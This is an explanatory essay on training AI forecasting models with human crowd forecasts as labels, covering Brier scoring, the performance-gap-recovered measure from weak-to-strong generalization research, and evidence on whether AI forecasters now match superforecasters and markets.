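# Human crowd forecasts as weak supervisors of stronger forecasting models

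## What does it mean for a forecasting crowd to supervise a stronger model?

A forecasting model is a language model trained to put probabilities on future events, such as an election result or the outbreak of a war. Training moves the model's answers towards target answers, called labels. For a question that has already resolved, the natural label is the outcome, recorded as 1 for yes or 0 for no. This is an outcome label. For a question that is still open, a developer can pool many human forecasts into one probability, called a crowd forecast, and train the model to give that number. A crowd forecast used as a training target is a crowd label. This is a normal way to train a model that forecasts worse than the crowd, but it is odd once the model forecasts better, because a weaker forecaster is then supervising a stronger one.

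One such question is Metaculus' *Will there be a "World War Three" before 2050?* Metaculus is an online platform where members of the public make forecasts and build up track records. In early September 2026, the pooled forecast of about 3,300 people on this question was 22%. A trainer who wants an outcome label has to wait until 2050 or until such a war starts, whichever comes first. The trainer could drop the question, but a model trained only on questions that resolve quickly gets no practice on slow ones, which are often the ones people most want answered. The remaining option is to train on the crowd's forecast, using 0.22 as the label.

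Some questions never produce an outcome. Metaculus lets users ask what will happen if some condition holds, and annuls the question if the condition fails. Other questions are worded too loosely to settle. In *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the example of whether ChatGPT had a positive impact on English education. For questions that are still open, they suggest training on a market forecast from some time after the question date, which reflects at least some of the news in between. But a few months of news would remove little of the uncertainty from a question about 2050.

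### How a crowd forecast is formed

Metaculus shows a median of its members' active forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. In the platform's own example, three people forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, so the crowd forecast is 60%. When the person at 60% withdraws, the crowd forecast falls to 50%, even though the other two haven't changed their forecasts.

A second method is to weight people by skill. For years Metaculus also computed a forecast that gave more weight to members with better records, then extremised the result, moving it further from 50% to make up for known human biases. The third method is a market, where traders buy and sell a contract that pays, for example, one dollar if the event happens. Anyone who thinks the event has a 30% chance will want to buy at 22 cents, and people read the price at which trading settles as a probability. However, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026)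 repeats the economist Charles Manski's caution that when traders hold different beliefs, the price need not equal their average belief, since it also depends on how much each of them stakes.

Pooling forecasts works because people know different things and err in different directions, so much of the error cancels out. Metaculus adds that this holds only if the whole group isn't biased in the same way. An error made by a few members has little effect on the median, but one that most of them share ends up in the label.

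The label also changes over time. An earlier copy of the war question, from June 2026, shows Metaculus at 25%, compared with 22% in September. If the yearly risk of war were constant, the shorter window would have lowered the forecast only to about 24.8%. The rest of the fall came from news, second thoughts or a change in who was forecasting, and the forecast alone isn't enough to tell which. A single probability also hides disagreement among forecasters. *By 2100, will the human population decrease by at least 10%* (Tamay, 2018) is a question on the platform due to resolve in January 2100. By August 2025, the pooled answer of its 398 forecasters was 35%, with a displayed range of 10% to 60%. That range is lost if a trainer records only 0.35 as the label.

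### Scoring a probability when the event is uncertain

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over questions. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a running test of forecasting systems against people, gives the formula as (f − o)², where f is the forecast and o is 1 or 0. Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25.

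Suppose a forecaster says 70% on each of ten questions and seven of the events happen. Seven of the forecasts score 0.09 and three score 0.49, so the average is 0.21. This forecaster is calibrated, because events given 70% happened 70% of the time. Someone who said 90% on all ten would average 0.25, no better than someone who said 50% on all ten.

Calibration alone is a modest achievement, though. *Calibeating* (2022) contrasts two well-calibrated rain forecasters in a place where wet and dry days alternate. One says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. The other says 50% every day, which is calibrated because it rains on half the days. Their Brier scores are 0 and 0.25, respectively. The score therefore depends both on whether stated probabilities match frequencies and on how well a forecaster separates wet days from dry ones.

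For an uncertain event, the "truth" that a forecast should match is not the outcome but the best attainable probability, which an ideal forecaster would give from the information available at the time. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with a fair die. The chance of a six is 1/6, about 17%, whatever the die then shows. A forecaster who says 5% will score better than one who says 1/6 on five rolls out of six, but worse in the long run, with an average Brier score of 0.153 against 0.139.

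Lee and colleagues call this the hidden probability and calculate it in stages. Their example is a question asked in December 2023 about whether SpaceX would launch a spacecraft to orbit and return it by June 2024, with an early test before the launch. They use symbols for the probabilities, so the numbers here are made up. Suppose the test has an 80% chance of going well, and the launch has a 90% chance of success after a good test and a 30% chance after a bad one. The December probability is then 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. With these numbers, 0.78 was the right answer in December even though, by their account, SpaceX succeeded in March.

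With p for the best attainable probability, the expected Brier score of a forecast f splits in two:

expected Brier score = p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

No forecaster can change the first term. The second is the excess Brier score, which is zero only when f equals p. *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models* (2025) shows that a forecast 0.1 away from the true probability raises the Brier score by 0.01 on average. In the ten-question example, if p really was 0.7 each time, the best possible expected score was 0.21, even if that looks poor beside a score from easier questions.

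The best attainable probability depends on the information the forecaster has. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) gives the general result that, of all the forecasts one could compute from a given set of inputs, the probability of the event given those inputs has the best expected score. An intelligence officer with better inputs has a different best attainable probability for the same war. Nobody can look up either probability, so forecasters have to settle for scoring against outcomes over many questions.

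So a trainer has reason to want crowd labels even for some questions that have resolved. If the crowd had said 0.70 about the SpaceX launch, its label would be 0.08 away from the hidden probability of 0.78, while the outcome label, 1, is 0.22 away (and would have been 0.78 away after a failure). Over many similar launches, the 1s and 0s average out towards 0.78, but the error of a crowd that is always 0.08 too low doesn't shrink. With these figures, outcomes become the better guide, in expected squared error, from the 27th similar question onwards. Lee and colleagues reach a similar rule from simulations with noisy market estimates, finding that market forecasts are better where similar questions are few and outcomes are better where they are many. World wars are rare, so the rule would favor forecasts for questions about them.

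### Supervisor, student and ceiling

The vocabulary for learning from a less capable teacher comes from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know how people could train AI systems more capable than themselves. Small language models stood in for the people. The procedure has three steps:

1. Train a small model on correct answers, then have it label fresh examples. This is the weak supervisor.
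2. Train a much larger model on those labels, mistakes and all. This is the strong student.
3. Train the same large model on correct answers instead. This is the strong ceiling, which stands for everything the large model can do at the task.

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from supervisor to ceiling that the student covers. In forecasting, the crowd takes the small model's place, the student is the model trained on crowd labels, and the ceiling is the same model trained on outcomes. Because a lower Brier score is better, the subtractions run from the crowd downwards:

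PGR = (crowd Brier − student Brier) / (crowd Brier − ceiling Brier)

If the crowd's Brier score is 0.110 and the ceiling's is 0.090, a student that scores 0.095 has a PGR of 0.75. A student that matches the crowd at 0.110 has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse than the crowd, at 0.115, has a PGR of −0.25. All three scores must come from the same questions so that the unavoidable term p(1 − p) is the same in each and cancels in both differences. PGR then compares only excess Brier scores.

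PGR may be unreliable because its denominator, the gap between the ceiling's score and the crowd's, may be very small. On questions that resolved in 2021, Metaculus' skill-weighted forecast scored 0.107 and its median 0.108. If a ceiling beat its crowd by only that much, a few lucky outcomes could move PGR to almost any value. If the ceiling does not beat the crowd at all, there is no gap to recover, and the crowd is not a weak supervisor. Whether current models beat the crowd by a real margin is an empirical question, which the next section covers.

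The ceiling is also less reliable here than in the original experiments. Outcome labels correctly record what happened, but they are noisy estimates of the best attainable probability, as the SpaceX arithmetic shows. A model trained on a small set of 1s and 0s may therefore perform worse than the same model trained on a decent crowd's forecasts. PGR could then exceed 1, which would mostly mean that the ceiling was too low.

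Lee and colleagues expect that a model trained only on market forecasts will struggle to surpass them. Burns and colleagues' student models surpassed their supervisors, though with simple training they usually remained well short of what they achieved when trained on correct labels. But the tasks were language benchmarks, chess puzzles and rating chatbot answers, and none involved a human crowd or future events.

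### Predicting the event and predicting the crowd

Burns and colleagues hoped that weak labels might only have to bring out what a large model already knows, since it has learned a great deal before anyone fine-tunes it. They worried that the model could instead learn to reproduce its supervisor, errors included, because it is trained to match the supervisor's labels. In forecasting, a model that uses its own knowledge predicts the event, and its answers tend towards the best attainable probability. A model that reproduces its supervisor predicts the crowd, so when asked about a war, it gives the number that Metaculus users would give. From here on, "imitation" means this second result.

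On most questions the two students give nearly the same forecast, because a good crowd is close to right. Their forecasts differ where the crowd makes an error that could be inferred from the question itself. The war question may be an example. The factors listed under it include rising military spending in every region of the world, which counts towards war, and nuclear deterrence, which counts against it. A student trained to predict the event has to estimate how much these factors affect the chance of war, while one trained to predict the crowd has to estimate how much they influence forecasters. Suppose, purely for illustration, that people give vivid dangers too much weight, so that the crowd's forecast is 22% when the best attainable probability is 12%. The first student predicts 12%. The second predicts 22%, which makes its expected Brier score 0.01 worse. Measured against the crowd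 label, however, the 22% forecast is perfect and the 12% forecast is off by 0.01, so training on this question pushes the student away from the better forecast.

A student model can imitate the crowd without seeing its forecast, by learning to work out what that forecast would be. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a cruder case, in which a model finds the market price in its search results or training data and repeats it. According to *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026), submitting the crowd's forecast unchanged on ForecastBench's market questions does well, earning about 81.5 on the Brier Index, a rescaled score on which higher is better. People can also copy the crowd, so Metaculus hides the crowd forecast at the start of many tournament questions. A developer can prevent a model from copying by withholding the price, but this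 does not stop a student that has learned to predict the price.

Given enough resolved questions, PGR would distinguish a faithful imitator, which would score near 0, from a student that predicts events, which would score closer to 1. But every term in the formula is a Brier score, which can't be calculated without outcomes. Burns and colleagues could calculate PGR because they chose tasks with known correct answers, and they point out that tasks beyond human evaluation won't have them. Trainers most want crowd labels for questions that lack outcomes, so they can't calculate PGR for the questions where they would want to know it.

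The crowd forecast also can't replace the outcome in the PGR formula, because a crowd scored against itself gets a perfect 0, which no student can beat. Karger and colleagues do use the crowd forecast as a temporary substitute when scoring forecasts on market questions. Until a question resolves, they score each forecast by its squared distance from the previous day's crowd forecast, reasoning that crowds tend towards the truth as the resolution date approaches. This is sensible for a question due next month but much less so for one due in 2050.

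The outcome in 2050 would be only weak evidence of which answer was better. If there has been no world war by then, the 12% answer scores 0.014 and the 22% answer 0.048, but an overconfident 2% would have beaten both. Even if 12% was the right probability, the student that gave it would need about 170 independent questions like this one for its expected lead to reach twice its standard error.

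## When is a forecasting model stronger than the human crowd?

A crowd is a weak supervisor only if the model is the better forecaster, or could become one. By late 2026, the best AI systems and the best human forecasters were roughly level on questions that resolve within a few months. It is less clear whether the AI forecasts contain information that market prices don't already reflect. There is very little evidence on questions that take longer to resolve, for which trainers would most want crowd labels. The answer also depends on which crowd supplies the labels and on what "stronger" means.

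### Three meanings of "stronger"

The simplest meaning is a better score, that is, a lower Brier score than the crowd's on the same questions. Leaderboards measure this.

A model can also add information to the crowd forecast even if its own score is worse. Suppose the crowd's excess Brier score is 0.010, the model's is 0.020, and their errors are unrelated. A plain average of the two forecasts then has an excess Brier score of 0.0075, which is better than either forecast alone. A model that repeats the crowd forecast gets the crowd's score but adds no information.

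Finally, a model can have latent ability, meaning that it would forecast better after training on outcomes. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, gives a small example of information that isn't apparent in raw answers. He asked 15 language models, without search, for probabilities on 94 questions from Manifold, a play-money prediction market. All the questions had resolved after the models' training data ended. The average of the models' answers had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 that anyone gets by always saying 50%. Douven then used 160 earlier questions to fit a weight for each model, and nine of the weights came out negative. The weighted combination scored 0.241 on the 94 new questions, so the answers contained some information, though not much.

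The weak-to-strong comparison depends on latent ability, because the strong ceiling is the model after training on outcomes. A model that loses to the crowd today might still beat it after that training. But if the ceiling doesn't beat the crowd, PGR no longer measures improvement over the crowd. Suppose the crowd scores 0.090 and the ceiling 0.100, where lower is better. A student that scores 0.095 is worse than the crowd, yet its PGR is 0.5, as if it had closed half the gap. A student that scores 0.085 beats both, but its PGR is −0.5. If the crowd and the ceiling have the same score, PGR is undefined because the formula divides by zero.

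The ceiling's lead over the crowd can't exceed the crowd's excess Brier score, and nobody knows how large that is for a good crowd. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports and 6% on film revenues. Daniel Reeves, who co-wrote the study, thinks the markets may already have been close to the limit of what anyone could predict. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog, replies that the percentages are based on an error measure that even useful knowledge barely improves. In the sports data, moving from the statistical model to the market helped half as much as knowing the teams' win-loss records. Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will eventually far surpass the best humans. If Reeves is right, a trained model will barely beat a good crowd, and PGR will mostly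 measure luck.

### Casual crowds, experts and markets

The same model can be stronger than one crowd and weaker than another. Metaculus's FutureEval benchmark compares AI models with the pooled forecast of its general membership and with its hand-picked Pro Forecasters. At the launch in February, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI models could pass the general membership by April 2026 and the Pros by mid-2027. In May, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, models without special forecasting software were approaching the general membership but were still far from the Pros.

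A liquid market should be a demanding standard, because anyone who spots an error can profit from correcting it. Even play-money prices are hard to beat without access to news. For each of his 15 models, Douven looked up the Manifold prices on the date when the model's training data ended, so in most cases the traders had no later news than the model. Every model, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, still did worse than the market, with a Brier score between 1.61 and 2.64 times as high. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, four Claude models without search scored between 0.183 and 0.192 on recent questions from the prediction market Polymarket. Forecasting the overall frequency of "yes" on every question would have scored about 0.216. Models without search can therefore beat the base rate, but much of a forecasting system's strength comes from looking things up. If a trainer gives the student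 no search tool, the crowd may be stronger even where the same model with search would win.

### The parity claim on ForecastBench

ForecastBench is the main test of AI systems against superforecasters, people selected for top records in forecasting tournaments. Half of the questions in each round are "dataset questions", which software generates from data series such as share prices and conflict records. The other half are "market questions", taken from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Some of these come from illiquid markets or from platforms that aren't markets.

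In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, had a one-sided p-value of 0.41. Two systems from xAI had p-values of 0.16 and 0.15, and one from Google DeepMind had 0.14. Each p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the AI system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. These values are too high to rule out equal accuracy, but they don't establish it, because a test on a limited number of questions can easily miss a real difference.

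The evidence is stronger on dataset questions. AI systems matched superforecasters on them in May, and by July 17 submissions ranked above the superforecasters on a preliminary leaderboard that uses only these questions. The Forecasting Research Institute points out that dataset questions suit language models, because much of the work is looking up data and calculating how often something has happened before. Market questions more often need judgment about one-off events, and Cassi's system was the first to rank above the superforecaster median on them too.

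That system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material, collects forecasts from several models and has another model analyze their reasoning before it gives a final number. Its record therefore doesn't show that any one of its models, trained alone on crowd labels, would start out ahead of superforecasters. In November 2026, Astral Codex Ten estimated that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind the specialized systems.

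The institute listed several caveats. It last collected superforecasts in 2024, so it has to estimate how the superforecasters would have done on later questions, and the estimate becomes less reliable with time. The results may shift as more questions resolve. The confidence intervals for many systems also overlap substantially with the superforecasters', which the institute says is more consistent with AI matching the superforecasters than with AI beating them.

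Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objected eight days later. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work to clients, so it has a commercial interest in the result. The article mainly complained that the human scores came from a single exercise in July 2024, in which superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. It cited randomized trials in which teams beat individuals. It also argued that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are lookup tasks. Good Judgment's earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, said that every question on the benchmark has a yes-or-no answer, while most of Good Judgment's clients need forecasts over several options or a range of numbers.

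These are good reasons not to conclude that AI systems match superforecasters at their best. They matter less for crowd labels, because a trainer who needs thousands of labels is unlikely to get teams of experts to discuss and update every forecast. The trainer would have something closer to a median of people who each forecast once. The institute announced a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026, but no results appear to be public yet.

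Good Judgment also objected that the AI systems might be copying the market. In earlier work by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had seen. Good Judgment also described a Financial Times test on Federal Reserve rate decisions, in which an AI system only matched the market. In its explanation of one forecast, the system wrote that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Good Judgment says superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions.

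### Tournaments against current human forecasters

Metaculus' tournaments avoid the problem of old human forecasts. On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. The Hindustan Times reported that other AIs finished second and fifth, and humans third and fourth. Hundreds of entrants competed on questions that included the price of Brent crude and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, a Texan working alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars. It beat the bots of four startups that had together raised more than $15 million.

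However, entrants to the Cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters. The scoring also rewards staying close to the answer for longer, which should help a bot that can update at any hour. In August, the forecaster Robert de Neufville, who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in Telling the Future (2026) that such placings were more like results from exhibitions than from strict head-to-head contests. The Cup also ranks individual entrants, while a crowd label pools many forecasts and a pool usually beats most of its members, so a high placing doesn't establish that a bot is stronger than the crowd that would supervise it.

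In FutureEval, Metaculus combines its Pros' forecasts into one team forecast, does the same for the best bots, and compares the two. Metaculus has hidden the Pros' forecasts from the bots to prevent copying. The scores below come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). Zero means the two teams did equally well, and a negative number means the Pros did better.

| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros |
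|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The Pros' lead was statistically significant in three of the four seasons in 2024 and 2025, but not in summer 2026 (p = 0.935). Good Judgment's remark in July that Pros had led every season by a large margin is therefore out of date. Wilson's summer results also depend on which bots form the team. A team of the ten best bots scored −0.26, while a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Four of the ten Pros individually beat every bot.

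In 2026, a team of top bots did about as well as a team of top humans, without seeing the humans' forecasts. This is probably the best evidence that AI systems have caught up with an expert crowd. But they haven't clearly passed it, and PGR requires a ceiling model that clearly outperforms the crowd.

### What a copied price would score

ForecastBench's designers show forecasters the current price or crowd forecast for each market question, so a good score on these questions may need no forecasting at all. A pseudonymous writer, Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what a forecaster would earn by submitting the displayed price unchanged. The calculation starts from ForecastBench's scoring rule, which compares each forecaster with the market:

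adjusted score = forecaster's Brier score − Brier score of the market price

Brier Index = 100 × (1 − √(adjusted score + C))

C is the average Brier score of the market price over all market questions, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. A forecaster whose answers equaled the market price would have an adjusted score of 0 and an index of 72.26. But the rule uses the price on the day forecasts are due, and forecasters see a price ten days older. On questions where both prices are available, the older one has a Brier score about 0.0076 worse. Adding this difference to C gives an index of 70.93, which Dominus calls the copier line.

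The August copier line, about 70.9, is well below the 81.5 that *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* reports for submitting the crowd's forecast. A harder pool of questions may explain the difference, because it lowers the index. By Dominus' reconstruction, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts dated from 2024 and hadn't changed, so index scores from different months are not comparable. In August the superforecasters were 4.67 points above the copier line and Cassi's system was 5.67 above it. Of 273 leaderboard entries, 204 were at or below the line.

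Dominus also tested each of 527 entries against the market. With so many tests, a few entries would beat the market by luck, so it applied a standard correction that limits the share of false discoveries to 5%. After the correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better. Without it, the two entries that appeared better than the market were Cassi's system, with an adjusted score of −0.0220 (p = 0.004), and the superforecaster median, with −0.0173 (p = 0.017).

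Dominus defends the uncorrected results on the grounds that other people had named both entries before the analysis. This is fair for the superforecasters, who were the benchmark's human standard from the start. It is less convincing for Cassi, since the Forecasting Research Institute singled out its system for ranking high on much the same data. The post also describes 442 entries as losing to the price they were shown, but the test uses the later price, which is harder to beat, so even an entry that copied the displayed price exactly could fail.

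The clearest evidence of what the price contributes comes from ForecastBench, which runs its own baseline models twice on the same questions, once with the price in the prompt and once without. Dominus found that seeing the price improved the score in 29 of 30 runs, by a median of 15.66 index points. The models typically scored 51.5 without the price, barely above the 50 a forecaster gets for always saying 50%, and 68.1 with it. That is still below the copier line, so these models would have done better to repeat the price than to adjust it.

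Only the baseline models were run both with and without the market price. Systems submitted by outside teams have no version without it. In August, 67% of the forecasts from one anonymous entry in the top 30 were within half a percentage point of a market price. This doesn't prove that the entry copied the market, because a good forecaster would often agree with a good market. The superforecasters also saw prices, and one of them wrote that the current price of 36% was "about right". A trainer who uses the superforecasters' median as a label is therefore partly using the market's forecast.

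*The Copier Line* is a forum post, though it links its code and uses public ForecastBench data. The index values follow from the formulas, but the underlying market scores are less certain because another analysis of the same benchmark gets different ones. Dominus reports scores of 0.083 for the superforecaster median and 0.100 for the market on 57 questions from the 2024 round. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, reports 0.087 and 0.131 on 56 questions. Both put the superforecasters ahead, but the two market scores differ by more than the lead Dominus reports, and it is unclear why.

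### Testing whether a model adds to the price

Subtracting the market's score from everyone's shows who beat the market, but not who knew something that it didn't. A model can match the market's score by copying it or by working out the same probability independently. Another can score worse because it is overconfident, yet still have useful information. The Vaticinus preprint tests for added information with a regression, which estimates how best to combine the price and the forecast:

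log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price + c × log-odds of the forecast

The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)). The test has three steps:

1. Fit the equation to resolved questions using only the price.
2. Fit it again with the model's forecast added.
3. Measure how much the second version raises the log of the probability given to what actually happened, averaged over forecasts.

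This gain is measured in nats. A gain of 0.09 nats means that the combined forecast typically gave the actual outcome about 9% more probability, for example 55% instead of 50%. If the model copies the price exactly, it adds no information and the gain is zero.

The weight on the forecast, c, becomes unstable when the forecast and the price are nearly the same, because many ways of dividing the weight between them fit about equally well. The gain in fit doesn't depend on that division, so it is more reliable in such cases.

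The gain has its own bias, because adding a variable always improves the fit to past data, even if the variable is pure noise. With N questions, a useless forecast gains about 1/(2N) nats on average, which is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.01 for 50. The preprint subtracts this amount, but the corrected gain is still too noisy to rank single models, so it reports the gain only for groups.

*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* applies the test to about 371,000 forecasts from 25 ForecastBench rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. The average gain from the benchmark's own model runs was 0.0012 nats, and it didn't rise over time, even though the models ranged from GPT-3.5 to versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Superforecasters gained 0.091 nats in the one round for which their forecasts are public. When both were compared on the same 56 questions, superforecasters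 gained 0.084 nats and the models lost 0.003. The 95% interval for the difference is wide, from 0.004 to 0.177 nats, and the models in that comparison date from 2024.

The paired runs help explain these results. Showing a model the price moved its forecasts closer to the price and improved its Brier score. But the gain beyond the price stayed near zero whether or not the model saw the price, so the better scores came from information the market already had.

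The preprint comes from a team that builds forecasting systems, and its human result is based on a single round. Its main finding also concerns standard models run by ForecastBench, not the specialized systems that top the leaderboard. Systems from outside teams did somewhat better, at 0.0040 nats, but this average falls to about zero without the best round. The test also does not measure latent ability, so a model whose answers add nothing to the price today might still add something after training on outcomes.

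Trading profits are another sign that a model has information the market price lacks. The Hindustan Times reports that FutureSearch bets where its AI's forecasts differ from the market price, and that its $100,000 portfolio on the prediction market Kalshi had grown by 6% since June. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history. The first result covers only a few months, and the second is hard to interpret because the most successful of many traders will have been lucky as well as skilled.

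### Where nobody has shown that models are ahead

Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary questions that resolve within months. The Forecasting Research Institute has also tested AI systems on conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if the Democrats win an election. According to Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, the systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions when the institute tested them around November 2025. Experts he interviewed thought that AI systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions, and a new benchmark was in preparation. People who ask such questions often want to know whether the election result would cause the crash. The institute is studying causal questions with the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see both outcomes.

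Astral Codex Ten writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, for example, they gave only a 5% chance that an AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics that year. Some experts see these errors as one large correlated mistake that won't necessarily recur. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from historical frequencies and adjusting a little doesn't suit this subject. If the model and the crowd are wrong in the same direction, averaging their forecasts won't cancel the error, and a high score on other questions doesn't make the model a stronger forecaster of AI progress.

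There is the least evidence about very long-range forecasts, because competent AI forecasters haven't been around long enough for a rigorous test over several years. The Metaculus Cup runs for four months, and the questions in Metaculus's spring FutureEval tournament covered events due between January and May. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the AI company Mantic, told the Hindustan Times that human judgment still has an edge over periods of years. The newspaper also cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, in which superforecasters could tell what would and wouldn't happen 300 days ahead as reliably as regular forecasters could at 60 days.

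## What happened when strong models were trained on weak models' labels?

In most experiments, a strong model trained on a weak model's labels has outperformed the weak model. It has also copied some of the weak model's mistakes, especially when they followed a pattern the strong model could recognize in the question. These experiments used tasks with known answers, and most measured only how often the strong model was right, so the results apply only partly to forecasting, where the best-known remedy for copying mistakes would make the model worse.

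### The original experiment

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. They turned 22 language benchmarks, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and sentiment, into questions with two possible answers, each correct about half the time. For each benchmark, they trained the small model on the true answers to half of the questions, then recorded the probabilities it gave on the other half. They then trained the larger model on those probabilities without rounding them, so its labels had the same form as crowd forecasts.

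In the chess task, the student had to find the best next move in a puzzle. The label was the move to which the small model gave the highest probability. The third task was reward modeling, or predicting which of two chatbot answers a human rater preferred. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots. The weak label was again a probability.

| Task | PGR with plain training | With larger students |
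|---|---|---|
| 22 language benchmarks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, above 0.4 for some small gaps in size | Falls |
| Reward modeling | About 0.1, almost never above 0.2 | Stays low |

A positive PGR doesn't mean the training helped. In chess, some students trained by much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model with no fine-tuning. A forecasting model that already beats the crowd could get worse from training on crowd labels and still have a positive PGR, so a trainer should also compare the student with the model before training.

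Burns and colleagues improved some of these results. In chess, they trained a slightly larger model on the small model's labels, then a still larger model on that model's labels, and so on up to the largest. This raised PGR, but the same method helped little on the language benchmarks and not at all in reward modeling. In reward modeling, training the student first on the text of the conversations, without any preferences, raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2.

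### Which tasks resemble forecasting

The language benchmarks mostly differ from forecasting. A physics exam question has a right answer, so the ideal probability is 0 or 1, and a large model may have seen similar questions in its original training data. Chess puzzles also have a best move that a strong enough player can find. But no text written before an election contains its result, and the ideal probability may be 0.6.

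Burns and colleagues worried that earlier exposure to the answers made their results too optimistic, so they ran a test with image models pretrained on unlabeled images. The weak supervisor was AlexNet, an older image classifier that was right on 56.6% of test images. Two students trained on its labels reached 60.7% and 64.2%, for PGRs of 0.58 and 0.42. So a student can outperform its supervisor even if all its labels come from that supervisor. However, each image has a correct label and contains the information needed to determine it.

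Reward modeling is the closest of the three to forecasting. Human raters can disagree about which answer is better, so even an ideal predictor would sometimes be wrong, and a good prediction may be a probability well short of certainty. Reward modeling also had the lowest PGR, which is a bad sign for crowd labels, but a weak one because Burns and colleagues don't know why it went so much worse than the language benchmarks. The task also differs from forecasting in that human judgments were the true labels and a small model was the weak supervisor, whereas in forecasting people would be the weak supervisors.

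### How much the students copied

The students quickly learned their supervisors' mistakes. In reward modeling, when the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on the true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of the first pass through the training data. The student was learning its supervisor's systematic errors rather than memorizing examples, since it had not yet seen any example twice.

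To measure the damage, Burns and colleagues checked the student against true labels throughout training and kept the version that scored best. This raised PGR by about 0.05 in reward modeling. On the language benchmarks, PGR was 0.15 higher than for the final version and 0.10 higher than for the version that best matched the weak labels. They call this cheating because it uses the true labels, which the student is supposed to do without. Someone training a forecasting model could legitimately use resolved questions to choose when to stop, provided that the best stopping point is the same for unresolved questions.

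Their second measure was agreement, the share of test questions on which student and supervisor give the same answer. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of yes-or-no questions. A perfect student would agree with it on those 70%. A student that agrees on 80% must share the supervisor's wrong answer on at least 10% of the questions. On all three kinds of task, plain training often produced agreement noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy.

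However, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did, even though they had more capacity to learn them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least from limited data. They warn that human errors may be easier to imitate, because models learn from so much human writing.

With unlimited data, they expect plain training to end with the student imitating its weak supervisor perfectly, which gives a PGR of zero. Similarly, in the mathematical framework of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answers. Part of the student's advantage in these experiments therefore depends on stopping training before the student learns the weak labels too well.

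Fine-tuning on weak labels didn't erase the useful information in the strong model. On a subset of the language benchmarks, Burns and colleagues used true labels to fit a linear classifier to the model's internal state, and it was right 72% of the time. When they fine-tuned the model on weak labels before fitting the classifier, accuracy rose to 78%, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning on true labels. A forecasting trainer could likewise train on many crowd labels first, then use outcomes to fit a small correction.

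### Errors with and without a pattern

An appendix to the paper tests whether the kind of error matters as well as the number of errors. The first experiment used science exam questions, which a language model had turned into long lists of numbers, called features. The supervisors were simple classifiers that used only some of the features. The student was the same kind of classifier but used all of them, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. Burns and colleagues compared three sets of labels:

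1. With labels from such a supervisor, the student barely improved on it and copied many of its errors.
2. With true labels flipped at random until they were no more accurate than the supervisor's, the student became much more accurate than its labels.
3. With labels from one supervisor plus random flips, the student ended up about as accurate as that supervisor had been before the flips.

In the last result, the student removed the noise but kept the predictable error. This result is the most relevant to crowds, because a crowd forecast is likely to contain both. If a crowd's errors behave the same way, more crowd labels will help the student remove noise, such as the effect of who happened to forecast that week, but not a bias that can be predicted from the question.

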